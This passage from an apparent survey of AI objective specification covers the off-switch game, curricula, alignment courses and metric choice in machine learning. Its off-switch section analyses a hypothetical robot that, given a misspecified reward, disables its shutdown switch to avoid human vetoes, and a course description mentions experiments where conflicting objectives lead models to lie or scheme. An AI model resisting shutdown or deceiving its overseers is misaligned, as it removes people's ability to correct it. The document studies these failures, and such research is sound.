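1 / (1 + exp(−u/β))

of allowing a booking worth u, where a larger β means a less reliable judge. With β = 10, she wrongly allows a booking worth −5 about 38% of the time, but one worth −20 only 12% of the time. In the example, deferring is then worth about 16.5, most of the way back to 18.

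The researchers don't want machines to defer to everyone. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch, because the car has a good estimate of what it should do and the toddler is a bad judge of whether it is doing it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise found that deference depends on the robot's confidence in itself and in the human.

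An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but designers also can't make a robot safe by giving it as much uncertainty as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer, but the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the available evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty made the robot less useful, and this effect grew with the number of actions it had to choose between.

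### What if the robot's beliefs are wrong?

Carey (2017) raised the main objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for games in which a machine helps a person whose objective it doesn't know. The machine's incentive to accept shutdown comes from its beliefs about what people value, and programmers can get those beliefs wrong. Carey constructed scenarios in which an error in the reward function removed the incentive.

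In the hotel example, suppose the programmers forgot that Harriet has to pay for the room, and the omission adds 50 to every estimate. Robbie now believes that the booking is worth between +10 and +110, although the true range is still −40 to +60. It therefore rules out a bad booking and treats any veto as a mistake. If it also believes that Harriet errs even 1% of the time, it expects to do better by disabling the switch. It then books every time, for a true average of 10 rather than 18. Harriet needs the switch because the programmers made a mistake they don't know about, and that same mistake leads Robbie to disable it.

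Carey therefore wants a machine to obey shutdown commands even if some of its beliefs are wrong, as long as a weaker assumption holds, for example that one small, verified module works correctly.

One reply is that a machine with a fixed objective does no better. If it is designed to treat its objective as certain and people as fallible, it has no incentive to accept correction. Some uncertainty about the objective at least protects against the errors the programmers anticipated. Another reply is that ignoring people is sometimes right, as with the toddler. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a disagreement over this behaviour, which Milli and colleagues argued is a feature and Carey argued is a bug.

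The first reply seems correct but limited. Uncertainty is better than false certainty, but it can't cover a consideration that nobody included. In the hotel example, the remedy is for someone to ask what else Harriet cares about before Robbie is switched on. This is ordinary specification work, which the off-switch calculation doesn't teach students to do.

### How far the change reaches

Russell and Norvig acknowledge in the introduction to their fourth edition that almost all of its technical material still follows the standard model, because almost all AI research does. They list four chapters with early results from the new approach. In the US edition, chapter 16 presents the off-switch argument, chapter 18 covers games in which a machine assists a person, and chapter 22 explains how to infer preferences from behaviour. Chapter 27 discusses the difficulties that people's choices are an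 unreliable guide to their preferences and that those preferences may be inconsistent.

In the Global Edition, Russell and Norvig give "Unknown Preferences" about four pages (543–547) and the section on inferring preferences about three (863–866), in a main text of more than 1,000 pages. A student can learn search, planning and deep learning from the rest of the book with an objective supplied each time. Russell seems to think that work on AI without a known objective has barely begun. In his 2022 essay, he calls on researchers to rebuild each area of AI without that assumption, and textbooks can't include this work until it has been done.

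The exercises have changed even less. The fourth edition prints none and refers students to a website, AIMA Exercises, whose chapter list (2021) follows the third edition's.

The off-switch argument appears in the chapter on simple decisions, but the website's exercises on that topic don't cover the off switch or unknown preferences. In the exercises for *Philosophical Foundations*, students write essays on the threats from AI and how to combat them, but don't have to choose an objective for a system.

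Yet *Making Simple Decisions* has some of the best specification exercises in the material discussed here, all from the older tradition of decision theory. In one, students measure their own utility for money by comparing definite sums with gambles, then plot the results. In another, they devise a protocol to find out how much a micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, is worth to them. The questions must cover both paying to avoid the risk and accepting money to take it, so students may discover that their two answers differ. In a third, they supply utilities for choosing an airport site, then work out what happens if avoiding noise becomes three times more important.

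These exercises come close to the "designed" row of the scale because two students could defend different answers to any of them, although only the micromort exercise requires a method. Another exercise is to prove that information never has negative value. A lecturer could turn it into an off-switch exercise by adding Harriet, and then ask which assumption fails first in a real product.

### Measuring preferences

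Poole and Mackworth's textbook comes closer to giving a procedure. The stated aims of *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1* (2023) include justifying the use of utility, knowing the assumptions behind it, and estimating the utility of an outcome. The estimation method extends the gamble described earlier for medical errors to any number of outcomes. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. Each outcome in between is compared with a gamble between the best and the worst. Its utility is the chance of the best outcome that would make the gamble just as attractive. Poole and Mackworth prove that if the person's preferences satisfy a short list of axioms, these numbers rank every gamble as the person would.

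Their example is a delivery robot that must choose whether to wear protective pads and whether to take a short route past some stairs or a longer, safer one. The slides list eight outcomes and include the question of what utilities, on a scale from 0 to 100, would be reasonable. Suppose the owner gives 100 to a quick trip without pads, 0 to severe damage, and 40 to the moderate damage that follows an accident with pads. The chance of an accident on the short route is 20%. Without pads, the short route is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80. If a quick trip with pads and no accident rates 95, wearing them is worth 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84, so the robot should wear them. If the extra weight bothers the owner more and the same trip rates only 85, wearing pads is worth 76, so the robot should not wear them.

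This is real practice in choosing an objective, but the outcomes are already fixed in the slides. They include damage, speed and weight but not a person on the stairs, and students can't add one by choosing the eight numbers more carefully.

For problems with many features, Poole and Mackworth multiply each feature's score by a weight and add up the results. To find a feature's weight, the student asks how much better things would be if that feature went from its worst value to its best while everything else stayed the same. This works only if the answer doesn't depend on the values of the other features. Speed, for instance, matters more for hot soup than for a letter, so a delivery company would need to score speed and cargo together.

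*Planning with Uncertainty*, in an earlier edition of the book, asks readers to consider whether each axiom is reasonable and, if they reject the consequences, to work out which axiom to give up. The *Exercises* for the third edition include a good test of the method. In one version, a person receives $1,000 and then picks either $500 more for certain or an even chance of $1,000 more. In the other, the person receives $2,000 and then picks either a certain loss of $500 or an even chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Someone who answers them differently doesn't have a single set of utilities to measure, and a designer who asked only one version wouldn't discover this.

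*Simple Decisions* (2022), a chapter of Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray's *Algorithms for Decision Making*, also has a section on eliciting utilities from people. Its example of a collision avoidance system has four outcomes, depending on whether the system gives an alert and whether there is a collision. Including needless alerts is useful because a system scored only on collisions would alert constantly.

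### Safety and fairness textbooks

Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) warns at length about proxies. It also has a chapter on what AI systems ought to promote, with candidates such as satisfied preferences, happiness and wellbeing. The same chapter covers ways to act when unsure which moral theory is right.

One way to choose a policy when moral theories disagree is to weight each theory's verdict by how plausible the theory seems. Suppose a student gives theory A a 60% chance of being right and theory B 40%. One policy scores 10 under A and −20 under B, for a weighted total of −2. A second scores 4 and 2, for a total of 3.2, so the student should choose the second, although it scores lower under the more plausible theory. Writing a reward function for a warehouse robot would still take much more work, and the method only works if the two theories' scores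 are on a common scale, which is disputed.

*Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, discusses how an aim is turned into a target variable. The book points out that creditworthiness is an idea lenders constructed for their own purposes, rather than a property people have, like height. A model that predicts it accurately is therefore predicting whatever the lender chose to record. The book also treats a mismatch between the target and the decision-maker's goal as a reason to doubt that an automated decision is legitimate.

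Their emphasis on measurement gives students a way to check a target. They can write down the concept, name the recorded quantity that stands in for it, and look for groups of people for whom that quantity is a poor measure of the concept. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the fault in the health-care algorithm in much this way. The check can show that a target is bad, but students can't use it to choose between two targets that are bad in different ways.

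### Applied guides

Books for practitioners are the most likely to give steps for choosing an objective. In *Designing Machine Learning Systems* (2022), Huyen connects a model's objective to the business's objective and shows that the same problem can have several formulations. To predict which app a phone user will open next, a developer could train a classifier with one output per app, but would then have to retrain it whenever the user installed a new app. A model that scores one app at a time would not need this retraining.

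Huyen also discusses a news feed meant to show engaging posts of good quality. A developer could train one model on a weighted sum of two losses, but would have to retrain it to change the weights. Huyen recommends training a separate model for each aim and combining their scores afterwards. Suppose one post scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.2 for quality, and another scores 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, the second post ranks higher, by 1.2 to 1.1. If engagement counts double, the first ranks higher, by 2.0 to 1.7. Like Bishop's advice to estimate probabilities first and weigh the errors later, this makes the value judgement easy to see and lets developers revise it without retraining, though somebody still has to decide how much engagement would justify a loss of quality.

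Google's free course *Introduction to Machine Learning Problem Framing* comes closest to giving beginners a complete procedure. Learners state the goal without mentioning machine learning, decide what the model should output, look for a label, and define success separately from the model's accuracy. In one example, an app should recommend useful videos, but no dataset records usefulness, so the course goes through possible proxies and explains the fault in each. Predicting clicks favours clickbait, predicting watch time favours long videos, and most users never press "like".

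The course then advises learners to pick the proxy with the fewest problems for their purpose. The number of problems is a weak criterion, because one serious problem can matter more than three small ones, and the app's owner may mind clickbait less than its users do. A team could instead use decision theory by describing how each proxy would affect the recommendations, asking users to compare the results, and choosing a proxy based on their answers.

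## Which students are taught to question objectives

Many students take only the AI classes their degree requires, so they may never encounter a textbook or course that treats the objective as a choice. Required classes are fairly easy to count from university websites, but it is harder to find out what lecturers teach in them. None of the surveys below includes a count of courses that have students choose an objective, so the evidence on this is indirect.

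### Required courses in AI degrees

Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) collected data for *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* from the websites of 569 four-year institutions, which together produced 86% of the country's computer science graduates in 2023. By April 2026 they had found 73 undergraduate AI majors and 89 AI minors. They analysed the 66 majors and 87 minors that published complete requirements.

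Of the 66 majors, 92% require a general AI course and 77% require a machine learning course. The majors that don't require a general AI course all require machine learning, so every student takes at least one class in which a lecturer could explain how to choose an objective. Only 25 of the majors (37.9%) require a course on AI ethics.

Minors have fewer requirements. Of the 87 minors, 78.2% require a general AI course and 24.1% require an ethics course. None requires both general AI and machine learning. Most (59) require only one course and let students choose the rest.

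Muzny and colleagues sorted courses by type but did not analyse their content. An ethics or machine learning course might spend three weeks on the choice of target variable or never mention it. The figures also leave out students who learn machine learning without enrolling in an AI programme. In 2026, 56% of the institutions had no AI programme, though many offer machine learning as an elective.

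### What the curriculum guidelines recommend

Professional societies publish guidelines about once a decade on what a computer science degree should contain. *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (Kumar, Raj and colleagues, 2024) is the latest set, written for the ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It divides topics into those for every graduate, those for students who study an area in depth, and optional ones. Of the 270 hours of teaching that every graduate should have, 12 are on AI, including 4 on machine learning.

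| Topic in the guidelines | Students who should learn it |
|---|---|
| Performance metrics for classifiers | Every graduate |
| Formulating an application as an AI problem, including "underspecified or ill-posed problems" | Every graduate |
| The objective function, for simple models such as least squares | Those who study AI in depth |
| Utility and decision making | Those who study AI in depth |
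| Preferences and utility functions | Optional |
| Maximum likelihood | Optional |
| Markov decision processes and inferring rewards from behaviour | Optional |

The guidelines' chapter *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* doesn't mention loss functions or reward functions by name. Under the guidelines, every graduate should learn roughly how neural networks train, but without the calculations. A graduate could therefore know how to measure a classifier's performance without knowing what quantity its training reduced.

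The entry on ill-posed problems is the best evidence that, under the guidelines, every graduate should learn some specification, but it gets very little time because it shares a three-hour unit with image generators, language models, fairness, privacy and sustainability. If a lecturer split the unit equally among its three topics, and the relevant hour equally among its five parts, formulating the problem would get 12 minutes. A lecturer could do much more by setting a project, and the chapter recommends spreading the unit's material through the technical classes.

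The chapter also lists sample learning outcomes, one of which is to "frame an application as a classification problem", including the output to predict. The example is recognising letters from a grid of pixels, where the target is obvious and nobody needs a proxy. Framing the problem would be much harder for a bank that wants to predict creditworthiness.

In another, more demanding outcome, students formulate an AI solution to a real-world problem and identify suitable data, techniques and "evaluation metrics/methodology". Two students could defend different answers, so an assignment based on this outcome could belong in the "designed" row of the scale, even though the outcome doesn't mention the target or the loss.

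Students should also be able to describe ethical issues in "the choices of data, preprocessing steps, algorithm selection" and the presentation of results. This list leaves out the choice of target, unless that counts as part of the data, so someone who checked the health-care algorithm against it could easily miss the algorithm's main fault.

The chapter makes preferences and utility functions optional, even though Norvig, who has complained that AI researchers take the utility function as given, was on the committee that wrote it. The compulsory part had to cover all of AI in 12 hours, so the committee had to leave a great deal out.

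Universities don't have to follow the guidelines, and Muzny and colleagues could not find any that had documented applying them to a whole curriculum. They mention a 2026 study by Xia, Li and Cheng, which found that existing AI courses match the guidelines well. But that study relied on word counts and on grouping courses with similar names, so it couldn't distinguish a course that supplies an objective function from one in which students must choose one.

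### What studies of syllabuses counted

Ethics classes are one place where students might discuss what a model should predict. Aljedaani and PD (2026), in *How AI Ethics is Taught*, examined 955 public syllabuses for AI-related courses at leading US universities and found AI ethics in 83 (8.7%). Most of these were for technical courses, which usually had one or two sessions on ethics. The common themes were algorithmic bias, privacy, transparency and social impact.

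This figure is much lower than the 37.9% of AI majors that require an ethics course, but both can be right. If only one of a major's 12 AI courses covers ethics and that course is compulsory, 8.3% of the major's syllabuses cover ethics, but every student takes the course. Counting syllabuses can therefore understate how many students study ethics.

Aljedaani and PD do not report choosing an objective as a theme, though some lecturers may teach it under the heading of bias. A session on "algorithmic bias" might use the health-care algorithm to warn about unrepresentative data or to explain how a bad target causes harm, but only the second use would teach students to question the objective.

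In *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026) looked more closely at how courses connect technical choices to harm. They have confirmed 16 relevant courses so far and mapped six in depth, coding each for the technical systems it covers, the harms it discusses and the professional skills it develops.

All six courses discussed harms. Some, such as one on human-centred AI, traced them to choices about design, data, models or evaluation. Others criticised large platforms without always connecting the harms to a particular choice. Zare and colleagues looked for skills including "problem framing", which is close to specification, but they don't report how many courses taught it. They found that courses rarely assessed professional skills explicitly and often left students to pick them up from projects or presentations.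 The sample can't represent ordinary machine learning classes, because they excluded purely technical courses.

Critics have long complained that ethics is taught separately from technical material. Zare and colleagues cite several earlier works on this separation, including *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (2020), in which Fiesler, Garrett and Beard analysed syllabuses. That analysis covered ethics teaching, so it isn't evidence of how machine learning lecturers present objectives. But a student who learns about loss functions from one lecturer and about harm from another may never have to connect the two.

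In *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) used a language model to score 24 syllabuses from 16 US institutions on 20 criteria. The model was given four roles, such as instructor and head of department. The criteria include the variety of assignments, the discussion of harm and the techniques for reducing bias. None concerns the choice of a target, loss or reward. "Clarity of Course Goals" and "Actionable Objectives" are about the aims of the course itself.

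One criterion scores how clearly the syllabus states whether the course is compulsory, so a clearly labelled elective would score as well as a compulsory course labelled just as clearly.

According to the reading lists, three of the 24 courses used *Fairness and Machine Learning* as a main text, so their students had a book that discusses the choice of target. Eighteen of the 24 courses were for graduate students, so this small sample contains little evidence about undergraduates.

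### What alignment and safety courses assign

Alignment is the work of making an AI system's objectives and behaviour match what people want, so courses on it deal directly with the choice of objective. According to the description of *CS 690S* (2026), a course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, standard machine learning "assumes that objective functions are provided as part of the problem specification". The course instead covers how to specify or learn objective functions, with sessions on reward hacking, models of human preference and reward design, and several on inferring a reward from behaviour.

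Students can complete the graded work without choosing an objective. They write critiques of their readings, take quizzes, and implement and evaluate learning algorithms. They also choose the topic of a final project worth 40% of the grade. A student who designs a reward for a household robot would have to decide what the system should achieve, but one who compares two existing algorithms on a benchmark would not.

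The second week of Stanford's CS120 covers reward functions and ways to encode human preferences (Stanford, 2025). A later guest lecture covers social choice theory, which studies how to combine the preferences of different people. This is useful for someone designing a reward for a hospital, where patients and managers may want different things. Assessment is mainly by weekly quizzes and a final project, which can be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations, so here too students can complete the course without designing an objective.

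Harvard's graduate course *CS 2881R* (2025) has one session on model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave, and another on reward hacking. The experiment planned for the first session was to test how well models follow someone else's specification. The one for the second was to show how impossible tasks or conflicting objectives lead a model to lie or scheme. Students who ran it would have had to construct the conflicting objectives themselves, but the weekly experiments were voluntary and earned no credit.

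For the midterm assignment, Harvard's students replicated a published safety result and added a small variation. The staff liked replication because it is hard to do but easy to check. However, the original researchers had already chosen what to measure, so students could do excellent work without questioning that choice. Automatic graders that measure accuracy similarly make work easy to check and let students do well without questioning the measure. Students had more freedom in the final project, which could be a longer replication or original research.

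A course in Japan comes closer to requiring students to study specification. *Beyond Prompting* (Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week graduate elective that 35 students took in 2024. One learning objective is to distinguish several safety concepts, including reward misspecification. In the midterm presentation, worth 30% of the grade, each team picks a failure such as hallucination or a badly specified reward, explains the risk, suggests ways to test for it and proposes one or two remedies.

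The final project and presentation are worth 50% of the grade. Each team must identify the people a system could harm, choose methods of evaluation, set clear criteria for success and justify its remedies. Setting those criteria is specification work, because two teams could defend different definitions of success. For a medical chatbot, one team might limit the number of dangerous answers and another might also limit needless referrals to a doctor. But students don't have to choose a target or a reward, and the course has no programming labs where they could see a system exploit a poor one.

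There is little evidence of how much these students learned. Nineteen of the 35 answered a survey. Of those, 16 said they had at least somewhat achieved the aim of reasoning about ethics and safety, and two said they had not achieved it at all. The university didn't test students before and after the course, and nobody graded the final reports blind for the study.

Phan and colleagues also compared six courses and programmes outside Japan with three in Japan, a selection they describe as illustrative. Those outside Japan usually combined machine learning, safety concepts and some practice in evaluation, while those in Japan concentrated more on ethics and general literacy. The researchers recorded whether students got practical work, such as attacking a model or auditing it for bias, but not whether students had to choose an objective.

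More such courses are appearing. The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) offers master's students weekly lectures and exercises on language models and AI agents. Its announcement doesn't describe the exercises, so it is unclear whether any involve specification.

### Do only volunteers learn this?

If students learn to question objectives mainly in alignment courses, the subject will mostly reach people who were already interested in it. The Japanese course is an elective. At Harvard, 274 people filled in an interest form for a class of roughly 70, and the staff selected students partly on an initial replication assignment. MIT AI Alignment, a student group, runs *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a voluntary eight-week reading group with a session on reward misspecification and specification gaming.

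In the national survey of AI degrees, Muzny and colleagues sorted AI courses into 13 categories, none of them for alignment or safety. This suggests that few degrees require a safety course, though some may, since a compulsory one could have been counted under "Responsible/Ethical AI" or "Miscellaneous AI".

But students don't have to take an alignment course to hear that objectives may be wrong. Most AI majors require a general AI class, and Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, which many universities use, now raises the problem in its introduction. A lecturer who assigns that chapter will reach students who had no interest in safety. Other students may hear about the problem in the ethics courses that 25 of the 66 majors require.

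Students may also learn parts of specification outside AI classes. The guidelines by Kumar and colleagues include a software engineering unit on product requirements and a human-computer interaction unit on understanding users' goals. Someone who has learned to ask nurses what a scheduling program should do could use the same skill to find out what a hospital's model should predict. They would still need to learn how a target or a loss can misrepresent the answer.

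Capstone projects, which students usually complete near the end of a degree, could give them the missing practice in choosing objectives. At least 16 of the 66 AI majors require one in addition to general AI and machine learning. Students get this practice if an outside client brings only a vague problem, because they have to decide what to predict and how to judge the result, but not if the client supplies a labelled dataset and asks for the highest accuracy.

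The claim about volunteers therefore seems right for sustained teaching on reward design and human preferences, but too strong for brief warnings about bad objectives. It also depends on volunteers getting the practice that other students miss, but in the courses at Stanford, UMass and Harvard, they can apparently finish the graded work without choosing and defending an objective.

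## How practitioners choose prediction targets and metrics

Practitioners have to turn an employer's aim into a quantity that a model can predict. They may follow custom when they choose which recorded quantity to use as the target, which loss to train on, or which metric to report. A team may follow custom in one of these choices but not in another. For example, it may argue about its target for months and then report accuracy because everyone else does.

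### From "good leads" to a credit score above 500

Passi and Barocas drew on six months that one of them spent as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company in 2017. A subsidiary they call CarCorp collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor or short credit histories, and sold these leads to car dealers. The project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

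| What made a lead good | What the model would predict | Why the team moved on |
|---|---|---|
| It brought the dealer business | Nothing yet | Staff disagreed about quality, but settled on whether the person could get a loan |
| A particular dealer would finance the person | Which dealer would approve each person | Few dealers shared their decisions |
| The person had a high credit score | The range containing the score | CarCorp had ranges for only about 10% of its leads, and its suppliers drew them differently |
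| The person's score was above 500 | Above or below 500 | The best model was only slightly more accurate than a coin toss |

Missing data caused most of the changes. CarCorp handled almost two million leads in 2017, but dealers had little reason to tell it whom they had approved. US law stopped it from getting exact credit scores without each person's consent, so it relied on the ranges that some suppliers provided. Different suppliers' ranges could overlap, such as 476–525 and 451–500.

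The cut-off was set at 500 because market analysis and word of mouth suggested that people above it were much more likely to get a loan. It also made the work easier, because the data scientist could put most of the overlapping ranges on one side or the other. But the range 476–525 spans the cut-off, and a great many leads fell into it.

Cost then limited what the team could try. Free tax data didn't improve the model. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but couldn't tell beforehand whether it would help, and decided against it. The company halted the project about two months later. One analyst blamed the difficulty of telling one kind of low credit score from another, although the original aim had been to send dealers better leads.

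The choice of target also affected who might get a loan. Suppose a woman has a credit score of 480, and one dealer has often approved people like her. A model of dealers' decisions would send her details to that dealer, but the credit-score model would reject her. But a model of dealers' decisions would also copy any prejudice in them, while a common credit-score cut-off might introduce dealers to customers they would have overlooked. Passi and Barocas argue that neither target is clearly fairer. The team moved from one idea of fairness to another while trying to get around a shortage of data, without explicitly debating which target was fairer.

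The researchers picked this one project because its changes of target were especially visible, though they saw something similar in several others. CarCorp's data scientists knew which target they would have preferred and told the business team to invest in collecting dealers' decisions, so the case doesn't show people accepting a label without thinking.

### How data scientists judge a target

Guerdan found a similar pattern in interviews with 15 data scientists in late 2023, eight from education and seven from health care. They judged a possible target by five criteria: whether it measured the right thing, how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, what resources it needed, and whether other institutions could use it.

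The practitioners were stricter about some criteria than others. Several had a fixed minimum for predictive performance, such as an AUC of 0.7. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) They were more flexible about whether the target measured the right thing, which no single number can measure. For example, one researcher who wanted to predict health complications from diabetes started with heart disease, but switched to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. Some of the model's inputs were kidney measurements closely related to the new target, so it was unclear whether the model had found a real predictive signal. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic.

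Others tested their targets more thoroughly. A data scientist at an online tutoring company used pupils' work on an early lesson as a proxy for reading ability, and checked it against proper test scores from the few schools that had them. Another refined the rules for labelling animal diseases over 20 to 30 rounds with a vet. A third abandoned a model that predicted coeliac disease test results well, because doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill and the clinic wanted to screen everyone.

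Even after testing, a target may not measure what the practitioner intended. One data scientist tried to measure students' "academic work ethic" by predicting their school grades from standardised test scores and treating a shortfall as a sign of poor effort. Suppose a student's test scores predict a grade average of 3.4, but her actual average is 2.9. She may be lazy, but she may also have an evening job or strict teachers. The model's predictions did match which students later stayed at college and graduated, but an evening job could also make a student drop out, so the match doesn't establish that the model measured effort.

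These interviews are good evidence that available data limit the choice of target, but weak evidence that practitioners accept whatever label they find. Guerdan's participants came from the research team's professional networks and all had training or experience in their field, so they may be more careful than most practitioners. Using an available label seems reasonable when it records what people care about, or when someone has checked it against a better measure for at least some cases. The tutoring company met the second condition, and its data scientist pointed out that little was at stake if the proxy was imperfect.

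### What education specialists object to

For *Lost in Translation* (2022), 15 education researchers and practitioners each discussed one of nine published machine learning papers on educational problems such as predicting dropout, marking essays and selecting graduate students. All 15 raised problems outside the model, either in how the papers turned an educational goal into a prediction task or in how the predictions would be used. Ten objected to reducing the goal to a single metric.

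Some of the specialists' objections concerned labels that researchers had made from test scores. If the pass mark is 60 and everyone below it counts as "at risk", a pupil with 59 gets the same label as one with 20, who needs very different help, and a different label from one with 61. Another specialist doubted that a general standardised test measured what pupils had learned in school, since the scores also reflect opportunities they have had elsewhere.

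Twelve of the 15 pointed out that a better prediction doesn't by itself improve anyone's education. A school may learn that a pupil has a 97% chance of dropping out and still have no teacher to spare to help. This objection applies even to a perfectly chosen target, so a developer also needs to ask what help is available before deciding what to predict.

All 15 specialists found problems, which isn't surprising because the interviewers asked them directly how well the task captured the educational goal. The specialists also picked the papers they were willing to discuss from a list. The result therefore can't show how common these faults are, though readers can check each objection against the paper.

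### Training on the customary loss

There is less evidence about how practitioners choose losses. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) write that practitioners generally train on squared error or log loss (another name for cross-entropy), largely because these are differentiable. They mention this as background and don't count how many practitioners do it. Janocha and Czarnecki's earlier remark that researchers neglect the loss wasn't based on a survey either. None of the studies in this section measures how often developers leave the loss or the decision threshold at a software default.

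There is a sound technical reason for the custom. Accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the threshold, so a small adjustment to the model usually leaves it unchanged and gives the training procedure no direction for improvement. Log loss provides that direction because it changes with every small change in a predicted probability.

Flores and colleagues also explain what the customary losses assume about costs. Suppose a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, where c is between 0 and 1. The best rule is then to act when the predicted probability p is at least c. For a patient who is ill, the model makes a mistake whenever c is above p, and the mistake costs 1 − c. Adding up the cost over all values of c gives

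∫ (1 − c) dc, from c = p to 1, = (1 − p)² / 2

which is half the squared error. If each value of c instead gets the weight 1/[c(1 − c)], the total is

∫ (1/c) dc, from c = p to 1, = −log p

which is the log loss. Training on either loss therefore prepares a model for every possible ratio of costs at once, and log loss gives extra weight to the extreme ratios. This supports the earlier argument for leaving the costs until after training.

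The argument is weaker when people already know roughly how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Suppose doctors agree that the threshold for a treatment should be between 5% and 20%. An ill patient would be treated whether a model gave a probability of 0.5 or 0.9, but the log losses are 0.69 and 0.11. Flores and colleagues propose versions of both scores for judging finished models that average only over the plausible thresholds. The two predictions would score equally well on these versions.

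### Reporting the customary metric

Metrics are much easier to count in published papers. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) sampled 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 195 evaluated a model. Many papers used more than one kind of metric, so the counts for each kind overlap.

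| Type of metric | Papers (of 195) | How it treats errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or error rate | 76 (39%) | Misses and false alarms count equally |
| F-score or overlap | 74 (38%) | Combines both kinds of error symmetrically |
| Precision | 48 (25%) | Counts false alarms but not misses |
| Area under a curve, such as AUC | 44 (23%) | Averages performance over many thresholds |

Only 31 papers reported whether differences were statistically significant, and 26 gave error bars or something similar. The researchers didn't record how many papers justified their metric or weighted errors by how serious they were, so we can't tell from the audit how rare either practice is. Most of the popular metrics in the audit treat different kinds of error alike.

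In the earlier screening example, accuracy favoured the more harmful of two models. F1, the commonest F-score, can miss such a difference too. Suppose two other models screen 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, and a miss is again ten times as bad as a false alarm. The score is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
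| Model A | 80 | 20 | 20 | 96.0% | 0.80 | 220 |
| Model B | 90 | 10 | 35 | 95.5% | 0.80 | 135 |

F1 can't separate the two models, although model B does much less harm.

More recent counts suggest that accuracy remains popular. Flores and colleagues used a language model to read 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Among papers with a yes-or-no classifier, about 56% reported accuracy at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and 61% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a conference on health, 79% reported AUC and 34% reported accuracy. The researchers checked only a few papers by hand, but found the counts reliable for these two metrics. The 2022 audit included tasks such as translation, so comparing its percentages with these can't show whether accuracy has become more common.

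AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it depends only on how the model ranks patients, which is a weakness for medical decisions. If a model halves everyone's predicted probability of illness, its AUC stays the same, but a patient with a 12% risk now appears to have a 6% risk and might miss a treatment given at risks of 9% or more.

Flores and colleagues match the metric to the decision instead:

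| | Threshold or number of places known | Not yet known |
|---|---|---|
| Each case decided separately | Net benefit | Squared error or log loss |
| Limited number of places | Precision among those selected | AUC |

Net benefit is the share of hits minus the share of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. In the screening example t is 1/11, so a false alarm counts a tenth as much as a hit. Model A scores 0.080 − 0.002 = 0.078 and model B scores 0.090 − 0.0035 = 0.0865, so net benefit correctly ranks B higher.

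The researchers think the top right-hand cell describes the most common situation, but few of the papers they surveyed used those scores to evaluate a classifier. A programme with limited places, such as the care-management scheme described earlier, belongs in the bottom row.

### Why people choose these metrics

A popular metric isn't necessarily a thoughtless choice. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) reports more direct evidence of why people choose metrics, drawn from 138 biomedical imaging competitions held between 2018 and 2022 whose organisers had to give reasons for their metrics. In about 33 of the competitions (24%), a substantial minority, the choice was based on common practice. Knowing that they would have to explain their choices may have led the organisers to find better reasons than they would otherwise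 have had.

Practitioners who follow custom can also spread mistakes. Precision normally means the share of a model's detections that are correct. In 2018, a well-known competition on finding cells in images introduced a "mean average precision" that also counted the cells a model missed. If a model finds 80 cells, misses 20 and makes 10 false detections, its ordinary precision is 80/90, or 0.89, while the competition's formula gives 80/110, or 0.73. Influential later papers adopted the competition's definition, so "precision" could refer to different quantities in different papers.

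*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) sorts problems with metrics into three groups. Problems in each group can make a weak model look good or a good one look weak.

- **The wrong kind of task.** Suppose a scan shows one large tumour of 10,000 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and four small ones of 50 voxels each. A model that finds only the large one detects 98% of the tumour voxels but misses four of the five tumours.
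- **A metric that doesn't suit the data.** The Dice score, which measures overlap and has the same formula as F1, is very sensitive to size. If a model misses one pixel of a 400-pixel structure, it scores 0.999. If it misses one pixel of a 4-pixel structure, it scores 0.86.
- **A suitable metric applied badly.** Suppose a model averages 0.9 on 90 images from one patient and 0.5 on 10 images from another. The average over images is 0.86, but the average over patients is 0.70.

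*Metrics Reloaded* aims to prevent mistakes in choosing metrics by asking researchers to describe their problem first. This "problem fingerprint" records what matters medically, such as a tumour's boundary or its volume, along with the size of the structures, the balance of the data and other properties. Researchers then follow a decision tree to suitable metrics. This makes the choice easier to explain, although researchers still have to know what matters medically.

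*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) says that developers often reduce evaluation to a few summary numbers, and that they should justify each metric by the data and the consequences of errors. The paper supports this recommendation with experiments on how metrics disagree, but it doesn't include a survey of what developers do.

### When the usual metric is useful

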